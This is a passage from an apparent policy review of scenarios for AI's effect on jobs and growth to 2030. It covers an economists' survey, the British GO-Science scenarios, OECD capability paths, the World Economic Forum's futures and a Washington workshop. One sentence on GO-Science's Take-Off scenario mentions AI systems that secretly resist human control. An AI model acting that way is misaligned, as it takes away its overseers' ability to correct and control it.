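Respondents answered before many of 2026's biggest advances. The slow scenario for 2030 describes AI systems that "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", which is already out of date. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counts solutions to 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months, during a wave of AI results. In mathematics, this looks like the rapid scenario, but that scenario also includes new energy-storage materials and personalised cancer cures, which need laboratory work as well as reasoning.

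In software, AI often finishes tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it has probably passed the slow threshold. It is less clear whether it has reached the moderate one. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that the company's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. This still falls short of AI reliably completing almost any five-day job by itself.

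AI is further behind the rapid scenario in office work, where that scenario has AI agents running a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive would. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

None of this evidence concerns robots or cars, and even the moderate scenario requires them to work almost anywhere in the United States. An expert panel in 2030 might have to classify a world where AI is as good at mathematics as in the rapid scenario, but robots are only as good at washing dishes as in the slow one. Still, with four years left until 2030, a 39 percent chance of slow progress looks too high unless robotics lags badly.

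In February 2026, the median economist on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate monthly survey, gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with a median of 10 percent in the main survey. Opinions may have started to shift before the main survey ended, but the gap could also reflect differences between the two samples. The panel's growth forecasts for the rapid scenario were similar to the main survey's, at 3.0 percent for 2030.

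A growth forecast built on these answers would barely change if rapid progress were more likely. If the probability of the rapid scenario rose to 40 percent and that of the slow one fell to 20 percent, the forecast for average growth to 2030 would rise from about 2.5 percent to 2.8 percent. It matters much more whether economists are right about what would happen in the rapid scenario.

### How far to trust the forecasts

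Nobody has a track record of predicting economies with AI this capable. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, not on economic forecasts 25 years ahead. Respondents also forecast some near-term figures, including unemployment in March 2026 and growth over 2026, which the authors can soon score. Good scores would be reassuring about respondents' general judgement but would be little evidence that their forecasts for 2050 are accurate.

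A more specific worry is that respondents anchored on figures the survey showed them. It displayed a chart of past values beside each main economic question, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. Respondents also saw an earlier panel's average answers on the scenarios, which were 30 percent for slow, 48 for moderate and 22 for rapid. The economists' average was almost identical for moderate, but eight points higher for slow and eight lower for rapid. Karger and colleagues could have measured the effect by hiding the charts and averages from a random half of respondents.

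In their written explanations, the economists gave specific reasons for expecting slow change, which partly answers the concern that they only extrapolated past trends. But most of those reasons also come from past technologies, which may be a poor guide if AI can help firms reorganise around it.

Karger and colleagues also asked experts to review answers that looked inconsistent or unusual and then removed some that remained contradictory. This lowered the economists' growth forecast for the rapid scenario in 2030 from 3.5 to 3.3 percent.

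A bigger problem is that respondents didn't always answer about the scenario as written. The most common departure was to assume faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The paper argues that this pattern was consistent enough to have little effect on its analysis of disagreement. The pattern could still have lowered the growth forecasts, since weaker robots would leave more work for people.

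### Forecasts for six policies

Respondents also predicted what each of six policies would do if the United States adopted it by the end of 2026. The table gives economists' median estimates for 2030 in percentage points, first overall and then in the rapid scenario.

| Policy and funding | Growth | Participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining credits of up to $25,000 a year; 0.5% payroll tax | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1.0 | 72% | 79% |
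| Unemployment benefits at 75% of past salary for up to 18 months; higher employer payroll tax | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62% | 64% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month; 15% value-added tax (VAT) | 0 / 0 | −2.0 / −2.0 | 37% | 48% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI, about $120 billion a year; 0.7% VAT | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 56% | 45% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, paid out to consumers | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 31% | 55% |
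| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more; 0.5% VAT | 0 / 0 | +1.0 / +2.0 | 14% | 57% |

Retraining was the policy economists favoured most. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that one extra percentage point of labour force participation would be about 2.76 million people. That increase would close the 2030 gap between economists' no-policy forecasts for the rapid scenario (60 percent) and overall (61 percent). Expecting retraining to achieve this seems optimistic, and several economists doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved.

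Some of these policies also have aims that growth and participation don't measure. Better unemployment benefits scored zero on both, yet most economists supported them, some because they would steady people's incomes. A planner who ranked the policies by the two forecasts would put these benefits level with the electricity tax.

The job guarantee had the largest expected effect on participation and the least support from economists, many of whom expected make-work. The 0.5 percent VAT meant to fund it would also raise too little. If a 0.7 percent VAT raises $120 billion, a 0.5 percent VAT raises about $86 billion, enough to pay about 2.8 million full-time workers $15 an hour, with nothing left for benefits or materials. The forecast for the rapid scenario implies about 5.5 million extra people in the labour force, so the Treasury would need at least twice the money if most of them took guaranteed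 jobs.

One economist noted that the "Manhattan Project" would make the rapid scenario more likely, so a government that chose it to increase growth might also need a larger safety net.

Economists gave none of the six policies more than a 15 percent chance of adoption by the end of 2026. Karger and colleagues thank seminar participants at the Congressional Budget Office for their feedback, so some federal budget analysts know the work. But the paper doesn't mention any agency that has changed a projection or a policy because of it.

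## The British government's AI Scenarios 2030

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which works for the government's chief scientific adviser, has written AI scenarios for officials to test policies against. It developed a first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. An updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, came out on 15 June 2026. GO-Science wrote it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The updated scenarios cover security and geopolitics as well as the economy, and they describe jobs and growth almost entirely in words rather than numbers.

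### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts for the 2023 exercise. The team began with five factors that were important and very uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries compete or cooperate over it. For each factor, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Picking one outcome for each factor gives 32 possible futures.

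The team then checked each outcome against every other and removed futures that combined incompatible outcomes, a technique called general morphological analysis. Five factors with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to check, and each incompatible pair rules out eight of the 32 futures. For example, if the experts decided that very weak AI could not be running most of the economy, they would remove all eight futures with that pair. Thirteen futures remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

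AI Scenarios 2030 did not include a vote on which futures were most likely, so if most of its final scenarios show poor outcomes for jobs, that is not evidence that job losses are probable.

The 2026 edition keeps this method and most of the old themes, with new text throughout. The main change is that labour displacement becomes a sixth factor. The 2023 edition included it under adoption, but GO-Science separated how widely people use AI from its effect on jobs in response to reviewers' comments. Two firms can use AI equally widely while one keeps all its staff and the other cuts jobs, so a single scale would hide the difference that matters most to an employment ministry.

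GO-Science also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

### What the scores mean

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each factor. The scale covers the range that is plausible for 2030, so even AI that scores 1 for capability is much better than the AI of mid-2026. A score of 1 for adoption means that individuals and businesses use AI regularly, though mostly for certain tasks and with little autonomy. A score of 5 for adoption means that firms have built AI into the whole economy and let it act largely on its own.

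A displacement score of 1 means that AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles, while a 5 means that it mainly replaces workers and few new roles appear. The scores only rank the scenarios. A displacement score of 4 doesn't mean twice as many lost jobs as a score of 2, and neither score corresponds to an unemployment rate.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Growth | Employment | Who gains most |
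|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Hardly any boost from AI | Losses mostly in junior roles | Customers, as suppliers compete on price |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Modest boost | Large layoffs in technology, finance and professional services | Many US, European and Chinese suppliers, and firms that use cheap AI |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Back to the rates of the early 2000s | Overall unemployment stable | Several US developers, but also workers through higher pay |
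| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Weak demand cancels nearly all the gain | Unemployment as high as in a recession | Two US developers; profits leave Britain |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | As fast as in the post-war boom | Unemployment higher than in a recession | Owners of assets and a US public-private partnership |

Even the Slow Burn scenario involves disruption. AI writes nearly all code by 2030, and many office workers spend their days managing AI agents. But progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short. Investors lose confidence in 2028, and many start-ups collapse. British business investment falls, although the country avoids a recession.

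In Open Frontier, AI is equally limited but more people lose their jobs. Free or cheap models that anyone can download and adapt perform almost as well as the best commercial ones, so businesses can build AI into their work at little cost. Businesses also give AI more autonomy. Workers who lose their jobs generally find new ones, often at much lower pay.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive work from 2029. Much of the scenario concerns AI systems that secretly resist human control, which would matter far more than the effect on wages. Its distinctive feature for economic planning is that it combines very fast growth with very high unemployment, much as Anthropic's extreme scenario for the United States does.

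Some of the capability descriptions are already becoming dated. In both slow scenarios, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing novel insights, but in 2026 AI has already solved many of the best-known open problems in mathematics. These results don't rule out the slow scenarios, which allow AI to beat experts where answers are easy to verify. However, GO-Science lists mathematics among AI's strengths only in its middle scenarios.

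### The same AI with different effects on jobs

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy show most clearly what the method adds. Both score 3 for capability and describe nearly identical AI, which can automate most tasks that a person could do remotely and complete projects that would take an experienced professional a month or more. Yet unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other.

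The price of computing explains part of the difference between the two scenarios. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI outruns the supply of electricity and data centres, so firms have to choose where to use it. In Transformation Economy, better algorithms and a larger supply of computing make an AI worker much cheaper than a human one. Legal and social concerns also keep people involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, whereas in Transformation Economy, competition from start-ups built around AI pushes older firms to accept the legal risk of removing people.

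Spending then widens the gap. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, and wages rise for workers who use it. Those workers spend more in restaurants and on building work, which creates jobs that AI can't do. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate jobs instead, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Lower wages and higher unemployment reduce spending.

This is close to the mechanism in Citrini Research's crash, but a country that imports its AI also loses income abroad. Citadel Securities replied to Citrini Research that the money firms save on wages becomes income for AI suppliers and their staff. That is true of the world as a whole, but if a London law firm replaces its junior staff with an American AI service, much of the new income goes to the United States and does little for shops in London. GO-Science expects finance and professional services,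 two of Britain's most exposed industries, to lose profits in this way.

GO-Science doesn't apply the point consistently. Americans also control the most advanced AI in Take-Off, but spending on luxury goods and an investment boom keep growth high. The text doesn't explain why owners in Britain would receive enough of the income to sustain that spending and investment in Take-Off but not in Transformation Economy. A Treasury official testing future tax revenue would need to know why, because the two scenarios lead to very different budgets.

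The scores also show that better AI does not necessarily mean more displacement. Open Frontier has weak AI and scores 3 for displacement, while Augmented Growth has much stronger AI and scores 2. Scenarios that vary only capability, as the OECD's paths to 2030 do, cannot represent this possibility. Neither can a single scale for adoption and job losses, since Augmented Growth has higher adoption but less displacement.

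Comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy can't show which cause matters most, because the two scenarios differ in all five of the other factors. An official who wanted to know whether liability law alone could prevent mass unemployment would have to write a version of Transformation Economy in which only the law changed.

### Why the scenarios leave out British policy and probabilities

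The scenarios assume that the British government takes no new action on AI, so that officials can test their own policies against them. This assumption is hard to follow completely. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, agree on shared safety standards for the most capable AI, which seems to require action from the British government. The legal limits that keep people involved in most tasks might also survive only if ministers resisted pressure to relax them. A department that treats Augmented Growth as the outcome of taking no new action could therefore underestimate the risk to employment.

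GO-Science declines to estimate how likely the scenarios are, arguing that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. RAND makes the same argument for robust policies. Probabilities would also be hard to assign because they add up to 100 percent only if the outcomes exclude each other, and GO-Science says the real future could combine parts of several scenarios or move from one to another.

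Its key findings nevertheless include some forecasts. For example, GO-Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. This counts against the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, but GO-Science does not say how strongly.

### Stated limits and a missing scenario

GO-Science acknowledges that its scenarios focus on technology and politics, and suggests that officials think further about inequality, education, loneliness and job quality. Shortages of energy and computing could restrict AI in more futures than the scenarios show, and public trust could be one of the main influences on adoption. GO-Science also warns that automation doesn't lead straightforwardly to productivity and growth, and says that more modelling is under way.

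The most important limitation that AI Scenarios 2030 acknowledges is its general assumption that more capable AI will be more widely used. GO-Science accepts that highly capable AI could be little used if access is restricted or if laws, habits and the way firms are organised hold it back. Fewer jobs would then be lost. None of the five scenarios covers that case. The two with low capability have adoption scores of 1 and 3, and the other three score 4 or 5.

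The lack of a scenario that combines Take-Off's capability with Slow Burn's adoption is a serious gap, because many experts expect something like that combination. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists expected generative AI to assist with only about a quarter of US working hours in 2030, even after rapid progress. A department could easily write the missing scenario and use it to test policies that depend on AI to raise growth, such as plans to pay for public services out of higher productivity.

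The scenario doesn't put a number on "recession-era levels" of unemployment, which could mean the peak of about 8.5 percent that Britain reached after the 2008 financial crisis or the peak of nearly 12 percent in the 1980s. Suppose unemployment starts at 5 percent and half of the workers AI replaces find no new job but keep looking. AI would have to replace about 7 percent of all workers to push unemployment to 8.5 percent, and about 14 percent to push it to 12. The added cost to the benefits system would be twice as large in the second case.

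### Who has used them

GO-Science recommends three kinds of exercise:

- **Backcasting:** officials choose the future they want and work back from 2030 to the steps that would lead there.
- **Stress testing:** they check how a policy would perform in each scenario and who would gain or lose from it.
- **Shocks:** they ask how an unexpected event could disrupt a policy or push the country from one scenario towards another.

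AI Scenarios 2030 also asks departments to choose indicators for judging which scenario is approaching, and to write more detailed scenarios for their own fields. The aim is for all departments to share one set of assumptions. That would help if, for example, the education ministry was expanding computing courses while the Treasury was preparing for a collapse in junior computing jobs.

GO-Science says that departments across government have used the first edition to stress-test policies, and that it remains in regular demand. GO-Science doesn't name the departments or policies, or say what changed as a result. The claim is believable, since GO-Science runs workshops and briefings for this purpose, but it comes from the office that wrote the scenarios.

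The work and pensions minister Andrew Western answered MPs' questions on AI and jobs on 8 September, 16 November and 30 November 2026 without mentioning the scenarios. The Commons Business and Trade Committee has been running an inquiry into AI and the workforce since March 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* describes the inquiry's subject as employment, skills and competitiveness. These topics overlap with the scenarios, but that is not evidence that the committee has used them.

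A clearer example comes from outside government. In the newsletter article *What's Plan B?*, the British policy commentator Freedman (2026) finds Transformation Economy entirely plausible if AI keeps improving at roughly its present rate and companies adopt it fairly quickly. Freedman estimates that youth unemployment could then reach 30 to 40 percent and says the government should plan on that basis. The estimate is Freedman's own; GO-Science says only that entry-level recruitment has collapsed in many sectors in this scenario. A department using the same scenario might assume half or twice that rate, which would undermine the aim of a shared baseline.

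### The AI Economics Institute

The government does have a new body that could supply the numbers, the AI Economics Institute (2026). DSIT's Future of Work Unit, which was already studying AI's effects on employment, became part of it in June 2026. The institute belongs jointly to the Treasury and DSIT, and its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and former chief economist of the IMF.

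One of the Institute's two main tasks is to collect evidence on how British firms use AI and what happens to their workers. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share data, and the Institute takes over the Future of Work Unit's arrangement with LinkedIn. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate and share insights about how people use AI. These data could help detect trouble before it shows up in the national unemployment rate, especially if they include how many junior staff firms are hiring.

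The other task is to build economic models and scenarios. In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) says it will work with GO-Science, the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England on the range of possible outcomes for output, jobs, prices and public finances. It also plans to model different speeds of adoption and different ways the economy might adjust, which are the differences between the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios.

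This is the best-documented continuation of the British scenarios, but it is further research rather than a change to a tax or benefit. The government announced the Institute a week before GO-Science published the 2026 edition, so that edition can't have been the public reason for it. The Institute says it doesn't set policy, and departments still decide what to do with its findings.

Its budget is small compared with the government's spending on AI security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, promised £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and how Britain should prepare. Ministers have since described the funding as £23 million. The same package included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million for protection against biological threats. Part of the difference arises because research on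 employment doesn't need laboratories, but the government probably also gives security a higher priority.

### The argument over a "Plan B"

Late in 2026, critics began to ask what the government would do if large job losses happened. Liz Kendall, previously the cabinet minister responsible for AI, published *Prepare or decline* on 30 November. Kendall (2026) argues that AI must be a top priority for the government and that "this has not been the case so far". She says jobs are arguably a more immediate concern than the existential risks that have dominated public debate.

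Kendall wants every department to have a strategy tied to the next Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, and a named AI minister, as each had for Brexit. This would give someone in each department a reason to use the scenarios. The article also notes that Britain no longer has a dedicated department to drive the work, although one helped found the AI Economics Institute.

Freedman reports a more specific criticism, which Kendall shares, that a recent report on youth unemployment by Alan Milburn, a former health secretary, assumes plenty of jobs will be available. Milburn acknowledges that AI could have a big effect but offers no alternative plan if it does. His proposals fit GO-Science's Slow Burn or Augmented Growth scenarios but could fail in Transformation Economy, where first jobs, rather than suitable young people, are in short supply.

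Andy Burnham, then four months into his term as prime minister, gave evidence to a committee of senior MPs on the day Kendall's article appeared. He said, in remarks Freedman quotes, "I had to be persuaded to appoint an AI Minister in the Cabinet", and added that he was now extremely relieved to have done so. This supports Kendall's complaint about priorities, but it is little evidence of whether officials had prepared for unemployment. Burnham's main announcement that day was about keeping humans in control of AI.

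The hearing did include an example of the preparation the critics want. Three days earlier, attackers using AI tools had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits. In the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Burnham said the government had rehearsed for such an attack and followed its plan by taking services offline. Regular payments continued, but people couldn't make new claims through the website. A similar attack during a wave of layoffs would do much more harm, so a plan for job losses should also cover how people would claim if the website failed.

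The government has responded to questions about job losses by pointing to research, training and the existing employment service. In July, an MP asked how officials were preparing job coaches to help workers threatened by AI. The government replied on 1 September, in UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026), that displaced workers would get support from work coaches, whose regular training now covers AI. It also mentioned £187 million for digital and AI learning and placements for people changing careers. A week later, UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026) listed the government's steps to reduce the risk of displacement: the new Institute, free AI training with a target of 10 million workers by 2030, and training, apprenticeships and work placements for young people.

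By 16 November the government had added that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", according to a later answer published by the UK Parliament. This is reasonable if "replacing" means dismissing staff, but in the American payroll data the gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring. On 24 November an MP asked specifically about graduate and entry-level jobs. The government replied six days later that it was monitoring AI's impact, and again listed the Institute and the training schemes (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026).

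GO-Science's scenarios suggest where these measures would fall short. AI training suits Augmented Growth, in which workers direct teams of AI agents. In Transformation Economy, the new jobs depend on manual skill, physical presence and human contact, so learning to use AI would prepare many people for work that was disappearing. Work coaches can help people find vacancies but can't do much if there are too few. Paid placements for young people might hold up better, because the state could keep offering first jobs after employers had stopped. But income tax revenue falls in that scenario while welfare spending rises, so placements would become harder to afford just as more people needed them.

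In their answers, the ministers don't say what would happen in such a case. They give no trigger for extra help, such as an unemployment rate, and no estimate of its cost. Displaced workers would still get some support, because Britain's benefits system automatically pays more people when unemployment rises. Departments may also have plans they haven't published, as the Department for Work and Pensions apparently did for a cyber attack. But benefits designed for short spells between jobs would poorly suit a scenario in which half of displaced workers don't find another job.

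The government's forthcoming ten-year plan is the obvious next place to address this. Kendall wants AI to feature throughout, and Freedman cites a report of a "last minute scramble" to add AI policies before publication.

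## The OECD and World Economic Forum scenarios for 2030 and the workshops built on them

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published scenarios in February 2026 that cover only technology, whereas GO-Science's also cover politics and jobs. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths for what the best AI systems could do by mid-2030. Governments have to work out for themselves what each path would mean for jobs, wages and taxes. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, published its own scenarios for jobs in January 2026. In July 2026, a workshop in Washington used some of the OECD's work to develop policy proposals.

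### Four paths for the technology

Hobbs and colleagues rate AI on nine abilities, from language and creativity to handling objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The paper also projects the length of task that AI can complete more than half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The three middle columns below give these lengths.

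| Path | Coding | Using a computer | Controlling a simulated robot arm | Ability scores | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 to 3 | Write detailed prompts, supply context and check the work |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | 3 hours | 1 hour | 2 to 4 | Define tasks clearly and review important decisions |
| Progress Continues | 24 days | Over a month | 2 days | 3 to 4 | Set broad goals and limits |
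| Progress Accelerates | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month | 4 to 5 | Collaborate where necessary |

In Progress Stalls, task lengths double once from their 2025 level and then stop growing. In Progress Continues, they keep doubling at the current rate. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10 percent less time. These small differences compound, so computer tasks reach three hours in Progress Slows and over a month in Progress Continues.

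The published figure of 24 days for coding tasks seems to use 24-hour days. AI could finish two-hour coding tasks in 2025, and the length was doubling every seven months. Eight doublings between October 2025 and mid-2030 would give 512 hours, or about 21 days of 24 hours. If the published figure uses the same unit, it equals more than 14 working weeks, and an official who read it as 24 working days would underestimate the projection by a factor of three.

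Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and an OECD expert group reviewed the drafts. The AI performance the specialists expected for 2030 matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, but all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The paper gives no probabilities.

Its evidence stops in October 2025, and AI's advances in coding and mathematics during 2026 have already gone beyond the lowest path, in which AI can do only some university-level mathematics in 2030. Progress could still stall, but planners should now assume that it would stall at a higher level.

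None of the paths determines an economic outcome. Firms keep adopting AI even in Progress Stalls, a scenario Hobbs and colleagues compare to passenger aircraft, which stopped getting much faster around 1960 although air travel grew enormously afterwards. To estimate economic effects, a ministry has to add assumptions about how many firms use AI, what they pay for it and whether they cut staff. It also has to decide which occupations are at risk, since a score of 4 for problem solving doesn't correspond to any particular job.

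The paper's eight variants help show which occupations might be affected. In Simple Robots, a version of Progress Slows, robots can do multi-step tasks even when the lighting, weather or clutter changes, so cleaners and warehouse staff might be at more risk than in the main version. In Digital-Only AI, a version of Progress Continues, AI has very limited physical abilities. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, a similar assumption protects builders' wages.

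The OECD's four paths reached more governments through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and many other experts. Countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the report series. The review presents the paths as plausible outcomes for 2030, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes.

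Governments shouldn't treat the two publications as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chaired the review and was one of the OECD's nine interviewees, and Hobbs and colleagues thank the review's writing team, including Clare and Prunkl, for their input.

### The World Economic Forum's four futures

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines two uncertainties: how fast AI advances and how many workers have the skills to use it.

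| | Many workers have AI skills | Few workers have AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advances exponentially** | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| **AI advances incrementally** | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

In Supercharged Progress, global growth approaches 10 percent a year. Many occupations disappear, and some workers supervise hundreds of AI agents. Countries that invested early in training avoid mass unemployment, but wages still fall sharply in most sectors. AI investment passes $1.3 trillion between 2025 and 2030. That total already looks low for a boom, since Citadel Securities put investment in 2026 alone at $650 billion.

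In the World Economic Forum's Age of Displacement scenario, training can't keep up with AI, so firms short of skilled staff automate instead. Technology does more than half of all tasks, up from 22 percent in 2025, and close to 90 percent of tasks in the most exposed sectors. Displaced workers crowd into care and gig work, which can't absorb them all. Tax revenue shrinks as the cost of supporting the unemployed rises, and some governments start taxing AI.

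In the Co-Pilot Economy scenario, an AI investment bubble has burst. AI skills become as common as basic computer skills were in the early 2020s, and most firms use AI to help staff rather than replace them. Labour productivity grows faster than the recent global rate of 1.5 percent a year. More than 40 percent of the skills that jobs require have changed by 2030, so even in this scenario workers need a lot of retraining.

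AI keeps improving in the World Economic Forum's Stalled Progress scenario, unlike in the OECD's similarly named Progress Stalls, but a shortage of skills causes much of the damage. A few firms gain while others struggle to profit from AI. Displaced workers move into less productive and less protected jobs, and young people find fewer ways into work. Skilled trades become more valuable.

The Forum developed the scenarios with corporate chief strategy officers and other experts. It names 32 outside contributors, mostly from companies such as Siemens, Volkswagen and Anglo American, and none from a trade union. Three work for Pearson, Udemy and Cornerstone OnDemand, which sell education or training products. The emphasis on skills may still be right, but a group that included unions might have chosen bargaining power as the second uncertainty. In the Forum's 2024 survey of more than 10,000 executives,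 54 percent expected AI to displace many jobs and only 12 percent expected it to raise wages.

The paper offers companies nine "no-regret" strategies, meant to make sense in all four futures. They include starting with small, low-risk experiments, planning technology and hiring together, improving data, and forming teams in which older workers learn about AI from younger ones. Some of the advice is specific to one future, such as avoiding dependence on a single AI supplier in the Age of Displacement or building up financial reserves in Stalled Progress.

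Not all nine strategies are free of regret. The list includes investing in AI agents, but the Forum names overcommitting to AI as one of the main risks in its Stalled Progress scenario. A strategy that is safe for one company can also be harmful when every company adopts it. A firm that automates in the Age of Displacement scenario may protect its profits, but the government has to support the workers the firm lays off.

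### What a two-by-two grid leaves out

The grid is easy to remember, but comparing two futures in the same row doesn't isolate the effect of skills, because the Forum changes other things between them too. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI cheap, while in the Age of Displacement a few powerful companies control the most important models and take much of the profit. Competition policy might therefore explain part of the difference that the Forum attributes to training.

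The skills axis also assumes the success of education reform, a policy that a labour ministry would want to test. In Supercharged Progress, education systems have already gone through a "radical redesign".

It is also unclear whether AI skills protect people's jobs. The Forum says younger workers generally know AI better, yet in American payroll data they are the group whose employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. Lack of experience could matter more than lack of AI skills, so a ministry shouldn't assume that teaching people to use AI will get them hired.

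The grid has no separate axis for adoption. Firms automate widely in the scenarios where AI advances quickly, and most use it only for limited tasks in those where it advances slowly. The grid therefore has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few firms use it. The British scenarios from the Government Office for Science also lack one, but they can separate adoption from job losses because they combine six uncertainties, which also makes the set harder to remember.

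### Working backwards in Washington

On 29 and 30 July 2026, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with civil society, held a workshop with the Windfall Trust, which also helped run the IMF's exercise. The organizers gave participants two scenarios for 2030. According to the Partnership's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, these scenarios drew partly on the OECD paper.

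In the Slow scenario, AI improves at a decreasing rate and mainly affects knowledge work. More people have unstable incomes, contract work or fewer hours than they want, but unemployment doesn't rise enough to prompt a political response. In the Fast scenario, AI and robots both improve faster than they do now. Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and owners of assets take most of the gains before governments can adapt their taxes and benefits.

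These roughly correspond to Progress Slows and Progress Accelerates, with the economic effects added. Progress Continues has no equivalent, even though it was one of the two paths closest to what the OECD's experts expected. A policy that works at both extremes will often work in between, but the middle case could have problems of its own, such as heavy office job losses while manual jobs remain safe.

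Participants worked backwards from 2030 to decide what to start in 2026. For example, if they want self-employed people to be able to claim unemployment benefits by 2030, and the benefits office needs two years of earnings records, it has to start collecting them in 2028. If passing the necessary law takes two years, someone has to start drafting it in 2026. Participants can then do the same for the other scenario and keep the actions that help in both. The method is good at identifying deadlines, but it can't show that a policy would work.

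The backcasting that GO-Science recommends starts from a future that officials want. Few people would choose either of the Washington scenarios, so participants first had to agree on what a better outcome would be. The answer depends partly on values, so it matters who took part.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, published in September, reports that there were 46 participants. About a third came from industry, including leading AI developers, and most of the others came from unions and civil society, with a few from multilateral and development institutions. The participants included an advisory committee. The Partnership on AI's list of committee members includes people from the AFL-CIO's technology institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the World Bank, as well as Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory, who helped write Anthropic's scenarios.

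Small groups revised a starter list of proposals and then voted on them. In the discussions about the United States, the proposals with more support were:

- higher taxes on wealth created by AI, through capital gains or corporate taxes
- wider collective bargaining
- public services that don't depend on having a job, built by expanding Medicare and Social Security
- more generous unemployment insurance that covers more people
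- a large expansion of training at community colleges and in apprenticeships

The reason for expanding existing programmes was that the Fast scenario might not leave time to create new ones. In the global discussions, participants favoured open AI models trained on local data and languages, worker protections in government purchasing rules, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and better international data on AI and jobs.

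The Partnership on AI calls these results a snapshot rather than final recommendations, and its summary gives no vote totals. The organisers promised not to attribute views to anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether staff of AI companies voted to tax AI wealth. That would be useful to know because a tax backed by both unions and AI companies is much more likely to become law than one backed only by unions.

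A government may learn more from the disagreements than from the votes. American participants generally wanted training in both scenarios. Participants in the global discussions tended to think training mattered most in the Slow scenario, and preferred public investment and social protection in the Fast one. So although training was popular, it is doubtful as a robust policy.

Some groups wanted triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have historically acted only after a crisis. A trigger based on the unemployment rate would probably never go off in the Slow scenario. A trigger based on layoffs that companies blame on AI would be unreliable. US employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, but some may have been using it as an excuse to reverse pandemic hiring. Triggers based on hours worked and month-to-month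 changes in earnings would fit the Slow scenario better.

Many participants doubted that their proposals were big enough for the Fast scenario. A fuller scenarios report was due in autumn 2026, and recommendations were due by the end of that year. The Partnership on AI reports no policy change from the workshop, though it says the US Department of Labor used the Partnership's 2023 guidelines in drawing up principles on job quality.

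### What a labour ministry could use

The OECD paper would help a labour ministry most in deciding which skills to teach, because it separates digital work from physical and social work. The Forum's grid mostly gives directions of change rather than amounts, so it is more useful for discussions with employers than for budgeting. The workshop's results are a guide to which proposals might attract a coalition.

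The ministry would still have to estimate how many people will need benefits. Suppose it has 30 million workers and decides that AI in the Progress Continues scenario could do a third of their work. If firms use AI for a quarter of that, AI does about 8 percent of all work. If a third of that work turns into lasting unemployment, about 830,000 more people are out of work. If firms use the same technology for half of what it can do, the number rises to about 1.7 million.

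## The IMF's exercise on slow and fast adoption of AI

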